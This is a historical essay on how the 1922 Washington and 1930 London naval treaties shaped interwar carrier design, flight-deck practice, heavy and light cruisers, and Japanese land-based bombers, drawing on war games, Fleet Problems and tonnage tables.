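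But the idea of converting them predated the conference. Navypedia, a reference site on warships, reports that American designers studied it in early 1921 and also considered building a new carrier from the material collected for the *Ranger*, another of the six. Navypedia infers that the navy already thought the battlecruisers obsolescent. That seems too much to conclude from design studies, which are inexpensive and routine. Britain had gone further and converted large warships without any treaty. During the war it turned the *Furious*, a near-sister of the *Courageous*, into a carrier, then did the same with the *Eagle*, an unfinished battleship.

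Without the treaty, some of the hulls would probably have been completed as battlecruisers. Others might have been cancelled to save money, since Congress did not want to pay for a naval arms race and Katō Tomosaburō did not think Japan could finish its programme. Navies could then have converted the cancelled hulls into carriers.

**Would anyone have paid for carriers this large?** The US Navy certainly wanted them. The Naval Historical Center's *Aircraft Carrier Preliminary Design Drawings* includes five designs for a large new carrier from the year before the conference, shown here beside the conversion. The displacements are "normal" ones, which include some fuel, so they are higher than the treaty's figures.

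| Date of drawing | Design | Normal displacement in tons | Speed in knots | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1920 | Study 1 | 25,500 | 29.5 | sixteen 6-inch |
| November 1920 | Study 2 | 35,000 | 32.75 | sixteen 6-inch |
| November 1920 | Study 3 | 34,500 | 34.75 | sixteen 6-inch |
| May 1921 | Scheme B | 39,000 | 34 | sixteen 6-inch |
| September 1921 | No. 2 | 39,000 | 34 | six 6-inch |
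| February 1922 | Conversion of the battlecruisers | 38,830 | 34 | eight 8-inch |

The General Board recommended Scheme B, one of the later designs, in June 1921, and the secretary of the navy approved it in July, according to the Naval Historical Center's *AirCraft Carrier (1922) No. # 2* (2008). The designers sent the secretary a revised version on 1 October, six weeks before the conference opened, and shelved it in November.

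Even with the secretary's approval, the navy still needed money from Congress. Tangredi says that Congress had never shown any interest in a carrier fleet as large as the treaty allowed, and that the navy's own planners had expected a much smaller one. After 1922 the navy could argue that it had to build up to the treaty limit to stay level with the other members, and Congress eventually accepted this.

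In June 1923, sixteen months after the treaty was signed, Moffett brought the *Langley* up the Potomac and had its pilots take off and land in front of President Harding. Winkler's *Flight Ops in Washington, D.C.* reports that Harding then reaffirmed his support for funding the two conversions. Moffett probably would not have needed the demonstration if the treaty had settled the matter.

Without the treaty, the United States would plausibly have had no large carriers in the 1920s, though the evidence is mostly about what Congress had failed to do by 1921. The case is weaker for Japan. After launching its first small carrier, the *Hōshō*, in November 1921, the Japanese navy decided it wanted two larger, faster carriers to work with the main fleet, and it chose the battlecruiser hulls for them.

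The table suggests that the conversions were no better than the carriers the navies would have designed from scratch. The General Board's design for a new carrier had the same speed and 850-foot waterline length as the conversion, and almost the same displacement. The conversion's 38,830 tons officially counted as 33,000 under the treaty's rules, so the new ship would have counted as about 33,000 too. Because its hull would have been designed for a carrier, it would also have avoided the conversion's cramped hangar and narrow stern.

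The treaty's cap on total tonnage encouraged navies to design smaller carriers, as it did smaller capital ships. Moffett argued that small carriers gave more deck area per ton, and after the conference he proposed five of 13,800 tons each. The General Board considered a 24-knot carrier for the battleships and a faster one for the scouting force, as well as a set of three in different sizes, before it returned to the idea of converting the battlecruisers.

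If the Americans had started in 1922 with 135,000 tons and no unfinished hulls to convert, they might well have built smaller carriers and learned only later that these could not accommodate the growth of aircraft. Tangredi similarly argues that even the keenest supporters of aviation preferred many small carriers until the two large ones proved themselves in exercises. On this view, the treaty preserved the large carrier even though its tonnage limit was pushing the navy towards small ones. This claim is narrower and better supported than the one he opens with.

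### A clause for two carriers and a cap on the rest

The treaty capped total tonnage only for capital ships and carriers, according to a 1922 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. The United States could build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as it could afford, but it could not build a third *Lexington*. The first two took up 66,000 of its 135,000 tons for carriers, which left 69,000 for all later ones.

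Japan's limit was tighter, at 81,000 tons. Two carriers of 33,000 tons would have used up more than four-fifths of that. At the official weight of 26,900 tons each, they left 27,200 tons, although *The Japanese Developments* (MacDonald, 1962) puts both ships at over 30,000. The lower figure also allowed each ship to carry ten 8-inch guns, because the treaty allowed only eight on such ships above 27,000 tons.

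The permission alone did little, as Italy's case shows. In January 1922, Italy's representative complained that the tonnage then on offer would allow only one carrier when the country needed two, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Cruiser Maximum*. The final treaty gave Italy 60,000 tons, enough for two carriers of the usual maximum size, but Italy never completed one.

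## Developing naval aviation under a carrier limit

The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* left the United States with 69,000 tons of its carrier allowance, enough for exactly three ships of 23,000 tons or five of 13,800. The *Langley* did not count against the limit because it was an experimental ship. The navy settled on five ships in September 1927, a few weeks before either of its big carriers entered service.

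### Three large carriers or five small ones

The Bureau of Construction and Repair, which designed the navy's ships, estimated that five small carriers would hold 6 per cent more aircraft than three large ones. Because the difference in capacity was so small, the choice depended on how carriers would fare in battle, and no navy had yet fought a carrier battle.

The best evidence available came from war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where officers fought imaginary campaigns under detailed rules for gunfire, bombing and damage. Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that these games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the American shift towards carriers. In one game for the class of 1925, two large American carriers met six smaller British ones with about the same total number of aircraft. The Americans did twice as much bombing and wrecked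 four British flight decks, but the British wrecked both American flight decks, so the two surviving British carriers would have controlled the air.

The college concluded that a few bombs would disable a large carrier as easily as a small one, so a fleet needed as many carriers as it could get. It also believed that carriers of all sizes launched planes at about the same rate, so five ships could get a force into the air faster than three.

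The case for many carriers relied heavily on a rule in the Naval War College's war games that only a shipyard could repair a bombed flight deck. If a crew can patch the deck at sea, a few bombs disable the ship for hours instead of a whole campaign, and spreading the aircraft over many ships matters less. The college did not change the rule until about 1937. In World War II, the crew of the carrier *Enterprise* repaired its deck after each hit and kept the ship fighting.

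Rear Admiral William Pratt, who became president of the college after advising on the Washington treaty, thought in 1927 that three ships of 23,000 tons might be best. He hoped to supplement them with carriers of 10,000 tons or less, which the treaty did not cap. The secretary of the navy had asked in 1925 about building such ships on cruiser hulls, but the designers thought they would be useless for any aircraft larger than a fighter. That left the 13,800-ton ship as the only way to get more carriers, and the General Board, which had preferred 23,000 tons a year earlier, changed its recommendation.

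Lieutenant Forrest Sherman, who did the detailed analysis for Pratt, looked to British practice for guidance. The British had turned a 10,000-ton carrier, the *Vindictive*, back into a cruiser, and were converting the *Courageous* and *Glorious*, of about 20,000 tons, into carriers. Sherman concluded that 10,000 tons was too small and 20,000 about right. As Friedman points out, Sherman seems not to have realised that the *Courageous* and *Glorious* were the only suitable hulls the British had under the treaty, so their size was not evidence of what the British preferred.

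### The *Ranger*

The president approved the plan for five carriers, one a year, on 31 December 1927. MacDonald's *Carriers from the Keel* reports that Congress authorised one of them in February 1929. This was the *Ranger*, the first American ship designed from the start as a carrier.

The *Ranger*'s designers put the number of aircraft ahead of everything else. They accepted a speed of about 29 knots instead of the *Lexington*'s 33 and left out the armour. They used nearly the whole upper deck as an open-sided hangar and put a light flight deck on top. The finished ship could operate 75 aircraft on 14,500 tons, or about five per thousand tons. The *Saratoga* carried at most 90 on an official 33,000 tons, or fewer than three per thousand.

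When the navy opened the shipyards' bids in September 1930, the lowest exceeded the money available by an estimated $2.16 million. Over the next month, the bureaus dropped the catapults, reduced the ammunition space and the arresting gear, and replaced the torpedo planes with bombers to avoid buying torpedoes. The ship still came out 700 tons over its design weight.

Alvey (2023), in *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact*, describes the *Ranger* as a product of both the treaty and the tight budgets of the 1920s. The treaty explains the ship's size, which was one-fifth of the carrier tonnage the United States had left, and the budgets explain most of the missing equipment.

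The *Ranger* later became a standard warning against small carriers. Tangredi says naval leaders thought it too dangerous to send the ship to fight in the Pacific, where it would have faced massed Japanese aircraft. Alvey disputes this, citing wartime dispatches that include a 1945 order from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the *Ranger* be ready for emergency combat. He adds that the *Wasp*, which did fight in the Pacific, was no faster or better protected. Nimitz could have given that order and still preferred to use other ships, but Alvey does show that the navy's use of the *Ranger* is weak evidence that it considered the ship a failure.

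### Two large carriers and a remainder

The navy lost enthusiasm for the *Ranger* design before the shipyard laid the ship's keel. In 1931 it nominally had 55,200 tons of its carrier allowance left, and Friedman lists three ways it considered using that tonnage: four more *Rangers*, three ships of 18,400 tons, or two of about 20,000 tons and a smaller one. Each plan provided about the same total number of aircraft, so the choice was between more ships and fewer that were faster and better protected.

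The War College had pushed for more carriers in 1927, but under a new president, Rear Admiral Harris Laning, it now argued for quality. Some officers wanted a carrier to stay beside the battleships and look after the planes that spotted for their guns. Laning replied that carriers in games and exercises often had to operate on their own, where their most likely attackers were enemy cruisers, so they needed high speed and some hull protection. The following year's games supported this argument. In one, American scouting forces surprised five British carriers near their own battleships and damaged all five flight decks.

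Moffett, who had argued for small carriers after the Washington conference, changed his mind too. By 1931 he told the secretary of the navy that a larger ship allowed more speed, armour and deck space, according to Tangredi. It also helped that the navy then hoped to put extra aircraft on cruisers.

The General Board chose two large carriers, the *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, and a smaller one, the *Wasp*, which used the remaining tonnage. The table uses MacDonald's tonnages and lists the *Enterprise* at the same figure as the *Yorktown*.

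| Carrier | In service | Standard tons | Left of 135,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | 1927 | 66,000 | 69,000 |
| *Ranger* | 1934 | 14,500 | 54,500 |
| *Yorktown* | 1937 | 19,800 | 34,700 |
| *Enterprise* | 1938 | 19,800 | 14,900 |
| *Wasp* | 1940 | 14,700 | 200 |

The *Wasp* is the clearest case of the tonnage cap determining a ship's size. The General Board had already concluded that a carrier needed at least 20,000 tons to be effective, but the Navy built the *Wasp* at 14,700 because the remaining allowance would otherwise have gone unused. The Board also asked for a 15,200-ton replacement for the *Langley*, but the treaty did not permit it.

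The table also shows how slowly the United States used its allowance. When the treaty expired at the end of 1936, the navy had 80,500 tons of carriers in service, not counting the *Langley*, and it did not reach the old ceiling until April 1940. Russell (2021) argues in *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict* that the treaties affected the design of fleets more than their size. This seems right for American carriers, at least until 1934, when the navy had authorised or earmarked nearly all of its allowance.

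The removal of the cap did not lead to a large carrier programme, which suggests that the cap had not been holding one back. The navy got one new carrier, the *Hornet*, in the 1938 programme and no other until the 1941 programme. When the General Board was asked in July 1938 to rank five design projects, it put a new carrier last. The treaty may still have had some influence, because Congress enlarged the fleet that year by adding the same percentage to every class of ship, which preserved the treaty's proportions. But the admirals also much preferred battleships to carriers.

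### Japan's 81,000 tons and the *Ryūjō*

Japan had 27,200 tons of its carrier allowance left after counting the *Akagi* and *Kaga* at their official weights. In 1929 it laid down the *Ryūjō*, a carrier of about 10,000 tons for 36 aircraft. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not yet count toward any treaty limit, so Japan could keep all 27,200 tons for later ships if the finished *Ryūjō* stayed within that size. The ship's size and date suggest that Japan built it for this reason.

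The *Ryūjō* carried fewer than four aircraft per thousand tons, a lower ratio than the *Ranger*'s, which supports the American designers' argument about very small carriers. But this ratio mattered only for ships that counted toward the treaty limit. In 1929 the *Ryūjō* did not count, so Japan could add 36 aircraft without using any of its carrier tonnage.

The London treaty closed this gap while the ship was still under construction, so the *Ryūjō* counted against the 27,200 tons. Japan's next two carriers, the *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*, were officially 10,050 tons each, according to MacDonald, which left 7,100 tons for the *Ryūjō*. Japan therefore stayed within its limit on paper only if it declared the *Ryūjō* at 7,100 tons or less and did not count its first carrier, the *Hōshō*.

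MacDonald puts the real weights of the *Sōryū* and *Hiryū* at about 18,000 and 18,500 tons. Those figures bring Japan's carrier total to about 100,000 tons, even if the *Akagi* and *Kaga* weighed no more than Japan said. The *Sōryū* and *Hiryū* entered service after the treaty expired, but Japan laid them down while it was in force.

### The flying-deck cruiser

The London treaty closed one loophole in the carrier limit but opened another. Article 16 let each of the three largest naval powers fit landing decks on up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage, and these ships counted as cruisers. The treaty allowed the United States 323,500 tons of cruisers, according to the text on NavWeaps, so a quarter was 80,875 tons, enough for eight ships of 10,000 tons.

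The negotiators wrote this provision deliberately. Pratt, who had gone to London with the American delegation and then became chief of naval operations, claimed credit for it. He told the navy, which disliked the treaty, that he had won an important concession.

The flying-deck cruiser would have had guns at the front and a flight deck over most of the rest. It could handle one squadron of aircraft and a full-size carrier could handle four, so eight flying-deck cruisers could handle as many aircraft as two extra carriers. In November 1931 Moffett's bureau estimated that the navy needed at least fourteen flight decks for a war. Six carriers and eight flying-deck cruisers would provide fourteen, though the bureau warned that even fourteen would not be enough against a major power.

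In the War College's games, the ships did well as scouts, finding the enemy early. The college thought a ship that did this was worthwhile even if it was then sunk. The ships did less well when players used them as small carriers. In a 1934 game between American and British fleets, each side had three of them. Air attacks sank all three British ships and one American ship, and wrecked the flight decks of the other two American ships.

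The idea of putting a flight deck on a cruiser had strong opponents from the start. In September 1930 the commander of the Battle Fleet called the combination "unsound in every way". A cruiser's job is to get close enough to use its guns, but a captain with a deck full of planes and petrol would be afraid to do so, because a single small shell could set the ship on fire.

Even so, the navy came close to building one. Tangredi reports that it unsuccessfully asked Congress for $20 million for an experimental ship in the 1932 budget. The designers produced contract plans, and the General Board included a ship of this type in the next year's programme, but the government abandoned that programme because of the Depression. The ship then lost its main supporters in 1933, when Pratt retired, Laning left the War College, and Moffett died in the crash of the airship *Akron*.

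By then the navy was also getting real carriers. In October 1934 Admiral Joseph Reeves, who had done more than anyone to develop American carrier flying and now commanded the fleet, advised against building even one ship of the design. He wrote that a 200-foot flight deck would restrict flying "to an intolerable extent", and that pilots already had many crashes on much longer decks. The secretary of the navy rejected the design in March 1935.

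The secretary's reason was that the navy needed all its cruiser tonnage for ordinary cruisers. The treaty did not count flying-deck cruisers against the carrier limit, but this exemption was much less useful because each one would have taken the place of an ordinary cruiser, and the navy was short of those too.

### More aircraft on each ship

Reeves had found a better way to get aircraft to sea, which was to put more of them on the carrier. He was a gunnery officer who had studied at the War College and then run its tactics department. In September 1925 he took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft squadrons, which mainly meant the eight planes on the *Langley*. In November he told his pilots that he planned to raise the number to fourteen and then higher.

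Landing was the obstacle, because the crew had to take each plane below on a slow lift before the next could land. In December 1925 the *Langley* needed 35 minutes to recover ten planes, and this was considered excellent.

Reeves had the crew leave the planes on deck. Wires across the rear of the deck caught each plane as it landed. The crew then freed it and pushed it forward, past a wire barrier that protected the parked planes from the next one to land. Once all the planes had landed, the crew rolled them back to the stern, ready to take off again. Naval Gazing (2025) adds that Reeves and the *Langley*'s executive officer, John Towers, gave each member of the deck crew a single job and a colour to go with it. For example, the men in green freed the plane from the wires, and the men in purple fuelled it.

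By August 1926 the *Langley* could land a plane every 90 seconds, down from three and a half minutes. Suppose that 28 planes, the number Reeves then hoped to carry, each have fuel for two hours. At the old rate, the last plane lands about 95 minutes after the first, which leaves it only 25 minutes of fuel for everything else. At the new rate, it lands about 40 minutes after the first, which leaves 80. A carrier that landed planes faster could use more of them and send them farther.

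The method was dangerous, and accidents remained common for decades. A pilot who missed the wires used to have an open deck ahead, but now he faced a barrier and a row of parked planes. The pilots resented taking such orders from Reeves, who was not a pilot himself. He thought the extra striking power was worth the risk.

According to Tangredi, Reeves eventually raised the *Langley*'s complement from 24 to 48 aircraft and the *Saratoga*'s from 74 to 90. A new carrier with the *Ranger*'s ratio of aircraft to tons would have needed about 3,100 tons to carry the *Saratoga*'s 16 extra planes. Other navies counted only the planes that fitted in the hangar. At the Battle of Midway in 1942, three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

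The treaty made this method more valuable but probably did not cause it. Reeves developed it when he had only one small carrier because the two big ones were unfinished, a delay unrelated to the cap. Friedman credits the War College, arguing that its games taught Reeves that a fleet had to launch as many planes as possible in its first strike. This is plausible, but Friedman notes that there is no record of what Reeves thought of the games, so it is an inference from what Reeves did next.

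### Fleet Problem IX

The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were ready for full operations by the autumn of 1928, just in time for the next Fleet Problem, the navy's large annual exercise in which two forces manoeuvred freely against each other. According to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011), the War College often supplied the ideas that these exercises tested.

Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, simulated an attack on the Panama Canal. The attacking fleet had the *Saratoga*, while the defenders had the *Lexington* and the army and navy forces based at the canal. The *Saratoga* left the rest of its fleet, swept wide to the south escorted by one cruiser, and launched its planes at the canal on 26 January. The raid surprised the defenders and succeeded, although they had more fighters. The umpires ruled that the *Saratoga* was sunk three times later that day.

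Friedman calls this the first demonstration of what a fast carrier could do operating more or less independently. It weakened the case for the *Ranger*, whose designers had given up speed to carry more aircraft, and helped the case for the *Yorktown*. In 1932 the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* together made a similar mock attack on Pearl Harbor.

The exercise was good evidence that a large carrier could cross a stretch of ocean quickly, get within range of a defended target and launch a big strike. It used real ships and planes in real weather and over real distances, all of which the War College could only simulate.

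The exercise was much weaker evidence about what would have happened after the planes reached the canal. They dropped no live bombs and nobody shot at them, so the umpires had to estimate both the damage and the losses. More than two years later, Laning wrote that the navy still did not know how effective anti-aircraft guns or air combat would be, and so could not be sure what aircraft would accomplish. The canal was also easy to find, unlike a fleet at sea. The three "sinkings" of the carrier could support either side of the argument, since an admiral who trusted them might conclude that a carrier could do great damage once and would then be lost.

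Exercises and games were most useful together. Russell credits the Fleet Problems with teaching the navy to defend against air attack by placing ships in a circle. Friedman says that a War College student, Commander Roscoe MacFall, devised the circular formation, and that Nimitz, who had seen it used, persuaded the fleet to adopt it. These accounts are compatible if the idea came from the games and the fleet then proved that real ships could carry it out.

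Ten years later, officers were still arguing about whether carriers should operate independently. After Fleet Problem XX in 1939, battleship officers accused Rear Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the carriers on their side, of fighting a "private war" against the enemy's carriers instead of supporting them. King answered that unless he dealt with those carriers first, the battleships would get no air support.

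### Bombers and flying boats

Neither treaty limited aircraft, so a navy could add as many as it could base somewhere other than a carrier. This helped Japan more than the United States. In the war both navies expected, the American fleet would have to cross the Pacific through island groups that Japan controlled. Japan could fly from those islands, while the Americans would have to rely on carriers. Pratt had warned in 1927 that the fleet would need more planes than Japan had on its carriers and shore bases combined, and the games showed that the American carriers could not hold that many, however the navy divided its tonnage.

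The Americans turned to flying boats, which could operate from sheltered water with support from a supply ship called a tender. In 1934 the navy began work on more tenders, and it later classed its new Catalina flying boat, which had a precision bombsight, as a patrol bomber. The navy could not try land-based bombers because Pratt had agreed with the army's chief of staff, Douglas MacArthur, to leave those to the army, and the agreement lasted until 1942. The flying boats made excellent scouts, but by 1941 they were too slow to survive against modern fighters.

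The Japanese navy had no such agreement to respect, and it invested in long-range land-based bombers. In 1932, according to MacDonald, it submitted a plan to have eight shore-based flying corps and one small carrier by the end of 1936, though it never built the carrier. Its twin-engined Mitsubishi G3M bomber first flew in 1935.

These bombers are often described as a response to the London treaty, which had limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines Japan was counting on to wear down the approaching American fleet. Cho (2017), in *International Relations, New Technology, and Adaptation of the Military Innovation*, concludes that aviation technology helped the Japanese navy respond to both treaties. The timing fits, since the plan for the flying corps came two years after the London conference. The bombers also did the same job as the limited ships. On this account, they would be a clear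 case of substitution.

But the timing also fits other explanations. Aircraft were rapidly gaining range, Japan already held the islands, and its army had invaded Manchuria in 1931, which made a larger war more likely. Japan's navy might well have bought long-range bombers without any treaty. The treaty's clearest effect was to restrict the alternatives, since new carriers and cruisers counted against a limited allowance and bombers did not. On 10 December 1941, land-based Japanese naval bombers sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya.

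## Building cruisers, submarines and torpedoes in place of battleships

Cruisers are a clearer example of substitution than Japan's long-range bombers. The 1922 treaty stopped nearly all battleship construction, but until 1930 navies could build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as they could afford.

Sims, Bosworth and colleagues (2005) write in *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* that the treaty made the General Board much keener on cruisers. In the First World War, navies had sent obsolete battleships and armoured cruisers on risky jobs such as bombarding coasts. The treaty scrapped those ships, and a commander with only eighteen capital ships would hesitate to risk one on a convoy. A cruiser with 8-inch guns could go instead, as a kind of junior capital ship. Japanese admirals similarly called heavy cruisers "semi-capital" ships and hoped to use them to offset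 their 60 per cent ratio in battleships, according to Webster in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*.

### Why 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns

The British *Hawkins* class was the basis for the treaty's size limit on cruisers and also led to its limit on their guns. Britain had designed these ships to hunt German commerce raiders, with 7.5-inch guns that could cripple a raider before it escaped. Other navies noticed that such a ship would also make an excellent raider. American planners responded by asking for a cruiser with 8-inch guns and a speed of 32.5 knots. By the time of the conference, they had spent two years on 10,000-ton designs and had decided that nothing smaller was worth building for the distances of the Pacific. The Japanese navy also chose the 8-inch gun, after the *Hawkins* visited Japan. The limits were slightly above what Britain had and about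 equal to what the Americans wanted, so nobody gave up much by accepting them.

The British and French had their own reasons for refusing a cap on numbers. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, adds that a cap did not seem urgent because the allies had shared out shipbuilding during the war, most had more small warships than they needed, and they were not yet competing in cruisers.

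Sims and colleagues date the building race from 1922, when Japan announced a large programme of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain also built large cruisers, although it said it wanted many small ones. In December 1926 a senior British admiral, Ernle Chatfield, proposed international talks on making future cruisers smaller. Yet according to Hansard (1930), the British Empire had laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918.

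Sims and colleagues find it "somewhat mysterious" that Britain built big cruisers so early and then opposed them. Perhaps the Admiralty disliked the type but built it anyway to avoid being outgunned.

### Three treaty cruisers

A designer limited to 10,000 tons could not combine thick armour, high speed and a full set of guns. The table compares Japan's first 10,000-ton class with the first heavy cruisers that the United States and Britain built under the treaty.

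| | *Pensacola* (US) | *Kent* (Britain) | *Myōkō* (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 1930 | 1928 | 1929 |
| Standard tons | 9,100 | 9,750 | 10,940 |
| 8-inch guns | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Speed in knots | 32.5 | 31.5 | at least 34 |
| Engine horsepower | 107,000 | 80,000 | 130,000 |
| Side armour in inches | 2.5 to 4 | 1, with up to 4 around the magazines | 4 |
| Torpedo tubes | six 21-inch | eight 21-inch | twelve 24-inch |

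The Admiralty wanted 33 knots for the *Kent*, and its chief designer intended to leave out the side armour. They compromised on 31.5 knots and an inch of steel on the sides. Reaching 33 knots would have required about 15 per cent more horsepower, and so heavier engines.

The French *Duquesne* class was more extreme, reaching 33.75 knots with no armour except 30-millimetre boxes around the magazines. In their next class, the French gave up some engine power for better protection.

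The Americans put guns first. According to Braisted, Captain A. H. Van Keuren, a naval constructor, later called the 8-inch cruiser "an artificial type" and complained that the General Board had sacrificed protection for speed and heavy guns.

The *Myōkō* appears to have beaten the other two at everything, but it was also 940 tons over the limit.

American designers made the opposite mistake. Anxious about the limit, they overestimated weights, and the *Pensacola*'s sister, the *Salt Lake City*, came out 900 tons lighter than planned. That much steel could have added more than 5 inches to an armour belt 300 feet long and 15 feet deep on both sides of the ship. The *Northampton*, from the next class, was 600 tons under. Sailors called these ships "tinclads". In later classes, the navy put the spare weight into armour. The early ships' protection was therefore thin partly because of the treaty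 and partly because the US Navy was inexperienced, having never before had to control weight so closely.

### How many each navy ordered

The United States was the slowest to start. Congress authorised eight heavy cruisers in December 1924, but President Calvin Coolidge left three out of the 1927 budget because disarmament talks were under way. Congress restored the money. The Geneva conference then failed, and by February 1929 Congress had authorised fifteen more cruisers.

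| Heavy cruisers | British Empire | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction, February 1927 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Built, building or planned, early 1930 | 18 | 23 | 12 |
| Built or building, February 1937 | 15 | 18 | 12 |

The 1927 figures are from Hansard (1927). The 1930 figures combine Braisted's American count with a statement by the First Lord of the Admiralty in the Auckland Star's *Treaty Results* (1930), and leave out the *Hawkins* class. The British total includes three ships that the government then dropped. The last row, from Hansard (1937), matches the limits the three navies accepted in 1930.

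Many of the planned ships had yet to be completed. In April 1930 the British Empire had 327,111 tons of completed cruisers less than twenty years old, Japan had 166,815 and the United States had 90,500, according to Hansard (1930).

Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), says that the treaty "re-channeled" the competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, so the ten-year holiday in battleship building was a fiction. He is right about cruisers, but calling the holiday a fiction is too strong. The United States gave up six battlecruisers and seven unfinished battleships in 1922. All 23 of its heavy cruisers together would have weighed about as much as the battlecruisers alone, and Congress took more than four years to authorise the cruisers. The navy moved part of its effort into cruisers, and the country saved much of the rest of the money.

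### The limits of 1930

The Admiralty wanted 45 cruisers to guard merchant shipping and expected twelve of them to be refitting or refuelling at any time. The other 33 would cover 80,000 miles of trade routes, or one ship for every 2,400 miles. Hall doubts that protecting trade required so many cruisers, because submarines had come closest to starving Britain in the First World War, and the ships that beat them were mostly destroyers. But if the Admiralty needed that many cruisers, it could not also afford to match the Americans in 10,000-ton ships.

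The London negotiators solved this by dividing cruisers into two groups according to their guns. The table lists the tonnage limits for the end of 1936, taken from the text on NavWeaps, and Japan's share, calculated from those limits.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60.2 |
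| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100.0 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75 |

The heavy-cruiser tonnage figures for Britain and Japan match the ships they already had or were building. Thirteen British ships at 10,000 tons and two at 8,400 come to exactly 146,800 tons, and eight Japanese ships at 10,000 tons and four older ones at 7,100 come to 108,400. The First Lord told Parliament that all twelve Japanese ships were 10,000-ton cruisers, but twelve ships of that size would have totalled 120,000 tons.

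The American figure was harder to settle. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, would not accept more than 18 American heavy cruisers, because he expected Japan to respond by demanding more than Australia and New Zealand could tolerate. The General Board wanted 21. In September 1929 President Herbert Hoover summoned its members to the White House, and cabinet officials then followed them back to their offices and argued with them until after eight in the evening. The Board accepted the British cruiser total but still insisted on 21 heavy cruisers for the United States. The American delegation in London agreed to 18 despite the Board's objection.

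The treaty also let the United States replace each of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. This figure was chosen to bring the American cruiser total almost level with the British total of 339,000 tons. Fifteen heavy cruisers, the light-cruiser allowance and three lots of 15,166 tons add up to 338,998 tons. The Americans therefore had to choose between equal tonnage and three extra heavy cruisers.

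### Why 69.75 per cent still split the Japanese navy

Japan had gone to London with three demands: 70 per cent of American tonnage overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The cabinet decided on these in November 1929, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*.

Japan got nearly all of its first demand. Seventy per cent of 526,200 tons is 368,340, and Japan fell 1,290 tons short, which is less than one large destroyer. Its heavy cruiser ratio was also above 60 per cent at first, because the United States agreed not to complete its sixteenth ship before 1936, its seventeenth before 1937 or its eighteenth before 1938. Japan's twelve ships came to 72 per cent of the tonnage of fifteen American ones. The Japanese delegates told Tokyo in a telegram on 14 March 1930 that Japan would in practice keep 70 per cent or more until the next conference.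 British codebreakers read the telegram five days later.

Senior Japanese officers still opposed the treaty. The overall percentage counted a ton of destroyer as equal to a ton of heavy cruiser, which these officers disputed. They also expected the United States to build its sixteenth, seventeenth and eighteenth heavy cruisers eventually. Parity in submarines did little to reassure them, because Japan planned to use its submarines to sink battleships, not to fight American submarines. It therefore cared about how many it had, and its 52,700 tons was about a third less than it had asked for. The difference was enough for twelve 2,000-ton submarines.

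The dispute over ratios reflected a disagreement about what the navy was for. Peter Mauch, in a commentary published with Webster, writes that the "treaty faction" thought the navy's purpose was to deter an American attack. They did not believe that even a 70 per cent ratio would win a war against American industry, and they expected an unrestricted arms race to leave Japan with a worse ratio than the treaty did. One of them, Admiral Suzuki Kantarō, said that only the mediocre could demand 70 per cent or nothing.

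The "fleet faction" thought the navy existed to fight the United States, which made 70 per cent the least it could accept. Its leader, Katō Kanji, had wept over the Washington terms and was now chief of the Navy General Staff. He and his deputy, Suetsugu Nobumasa, believed that Japan could reach 70 per cent by building if the talks failed. This was the weaker position because the United States had far more money and had just authorised fifteen cruisers, although Congress had not paid for most of them. Admiral Pratt accepted the terms because he did not expect Congress to pay for a fleet at the old 5:5:3 ratio by 1936.

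The General Staff was largely independent of the Navy Ministry, so the minister could not simply overrule Katō. When the government signed the treaty against his advice, his supporters accused it of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. Japan ratified it in October 1930, but the quarrel went on.

### Fifteen-gun light cruisers

Japan had now used up its heavy-cruiser allowance, but it could still build light cruisers. The treaty defined these by their guns, so a light cruiser could be as big as a heavy one as long as no gun was larger than 6.1 inches.

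The Japanese navy therefore announced the *Mogami* class, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and a speed of 37 knots on 8,500 tons. The low official tonnage helped because each ship's tonnage counted against Japan's light-cruiser total. The designers also made the turret mountings able to take twin 8-inch turrets, which the navy installed before the war. This design exploited a loophole in the treaty and let the navy exceed the treaty's limits sooner once it ended.

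An American 6-inch shell weighed 130 pounds, half as much as an 8-inch shell, but crews could load the smaller gun much faster, which reduced its disadvantage. In one minute, fifteen 6-inch guns firing eight rounds each would fire 15,600 pounds of shell, twice as much as ten 8-inch guns firing three rounds each. Admiral Jones, who had championed the 8-inch cruiser for years, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun when Hoover asked him for a figure in 1929.

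The comparison leaves out armour, which a heavier shell can penetrate from farther away. American designers thought in terms of an immune zone, the range of distances at which a ship's armour should keep out a given shell. For example, a cruiser might resist 8-inch shells fired from between 15,000 and 22,000 yards. Shells fired from closer would go through its side, while those fired from farther away would fall steeply enough to go through its deck.

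The US Navy had accepted the limit of eighteen heavy cruisers partly because its designers thought they could give a 6-inch cruiser a useful immune zone against 8-inch shells. They were working on a ship with about twelve guns when Japan announced the *Mogami*. Their twelve-gun design had an immune zone of only 1,600 yards, and a fifteen-gun ship could not have one. But the Naval War College found that fifteen guns would do better against the *Mogami*, so the navy chose fifteen for its *Brooklyn* class and gave up the protection that had justified the type.

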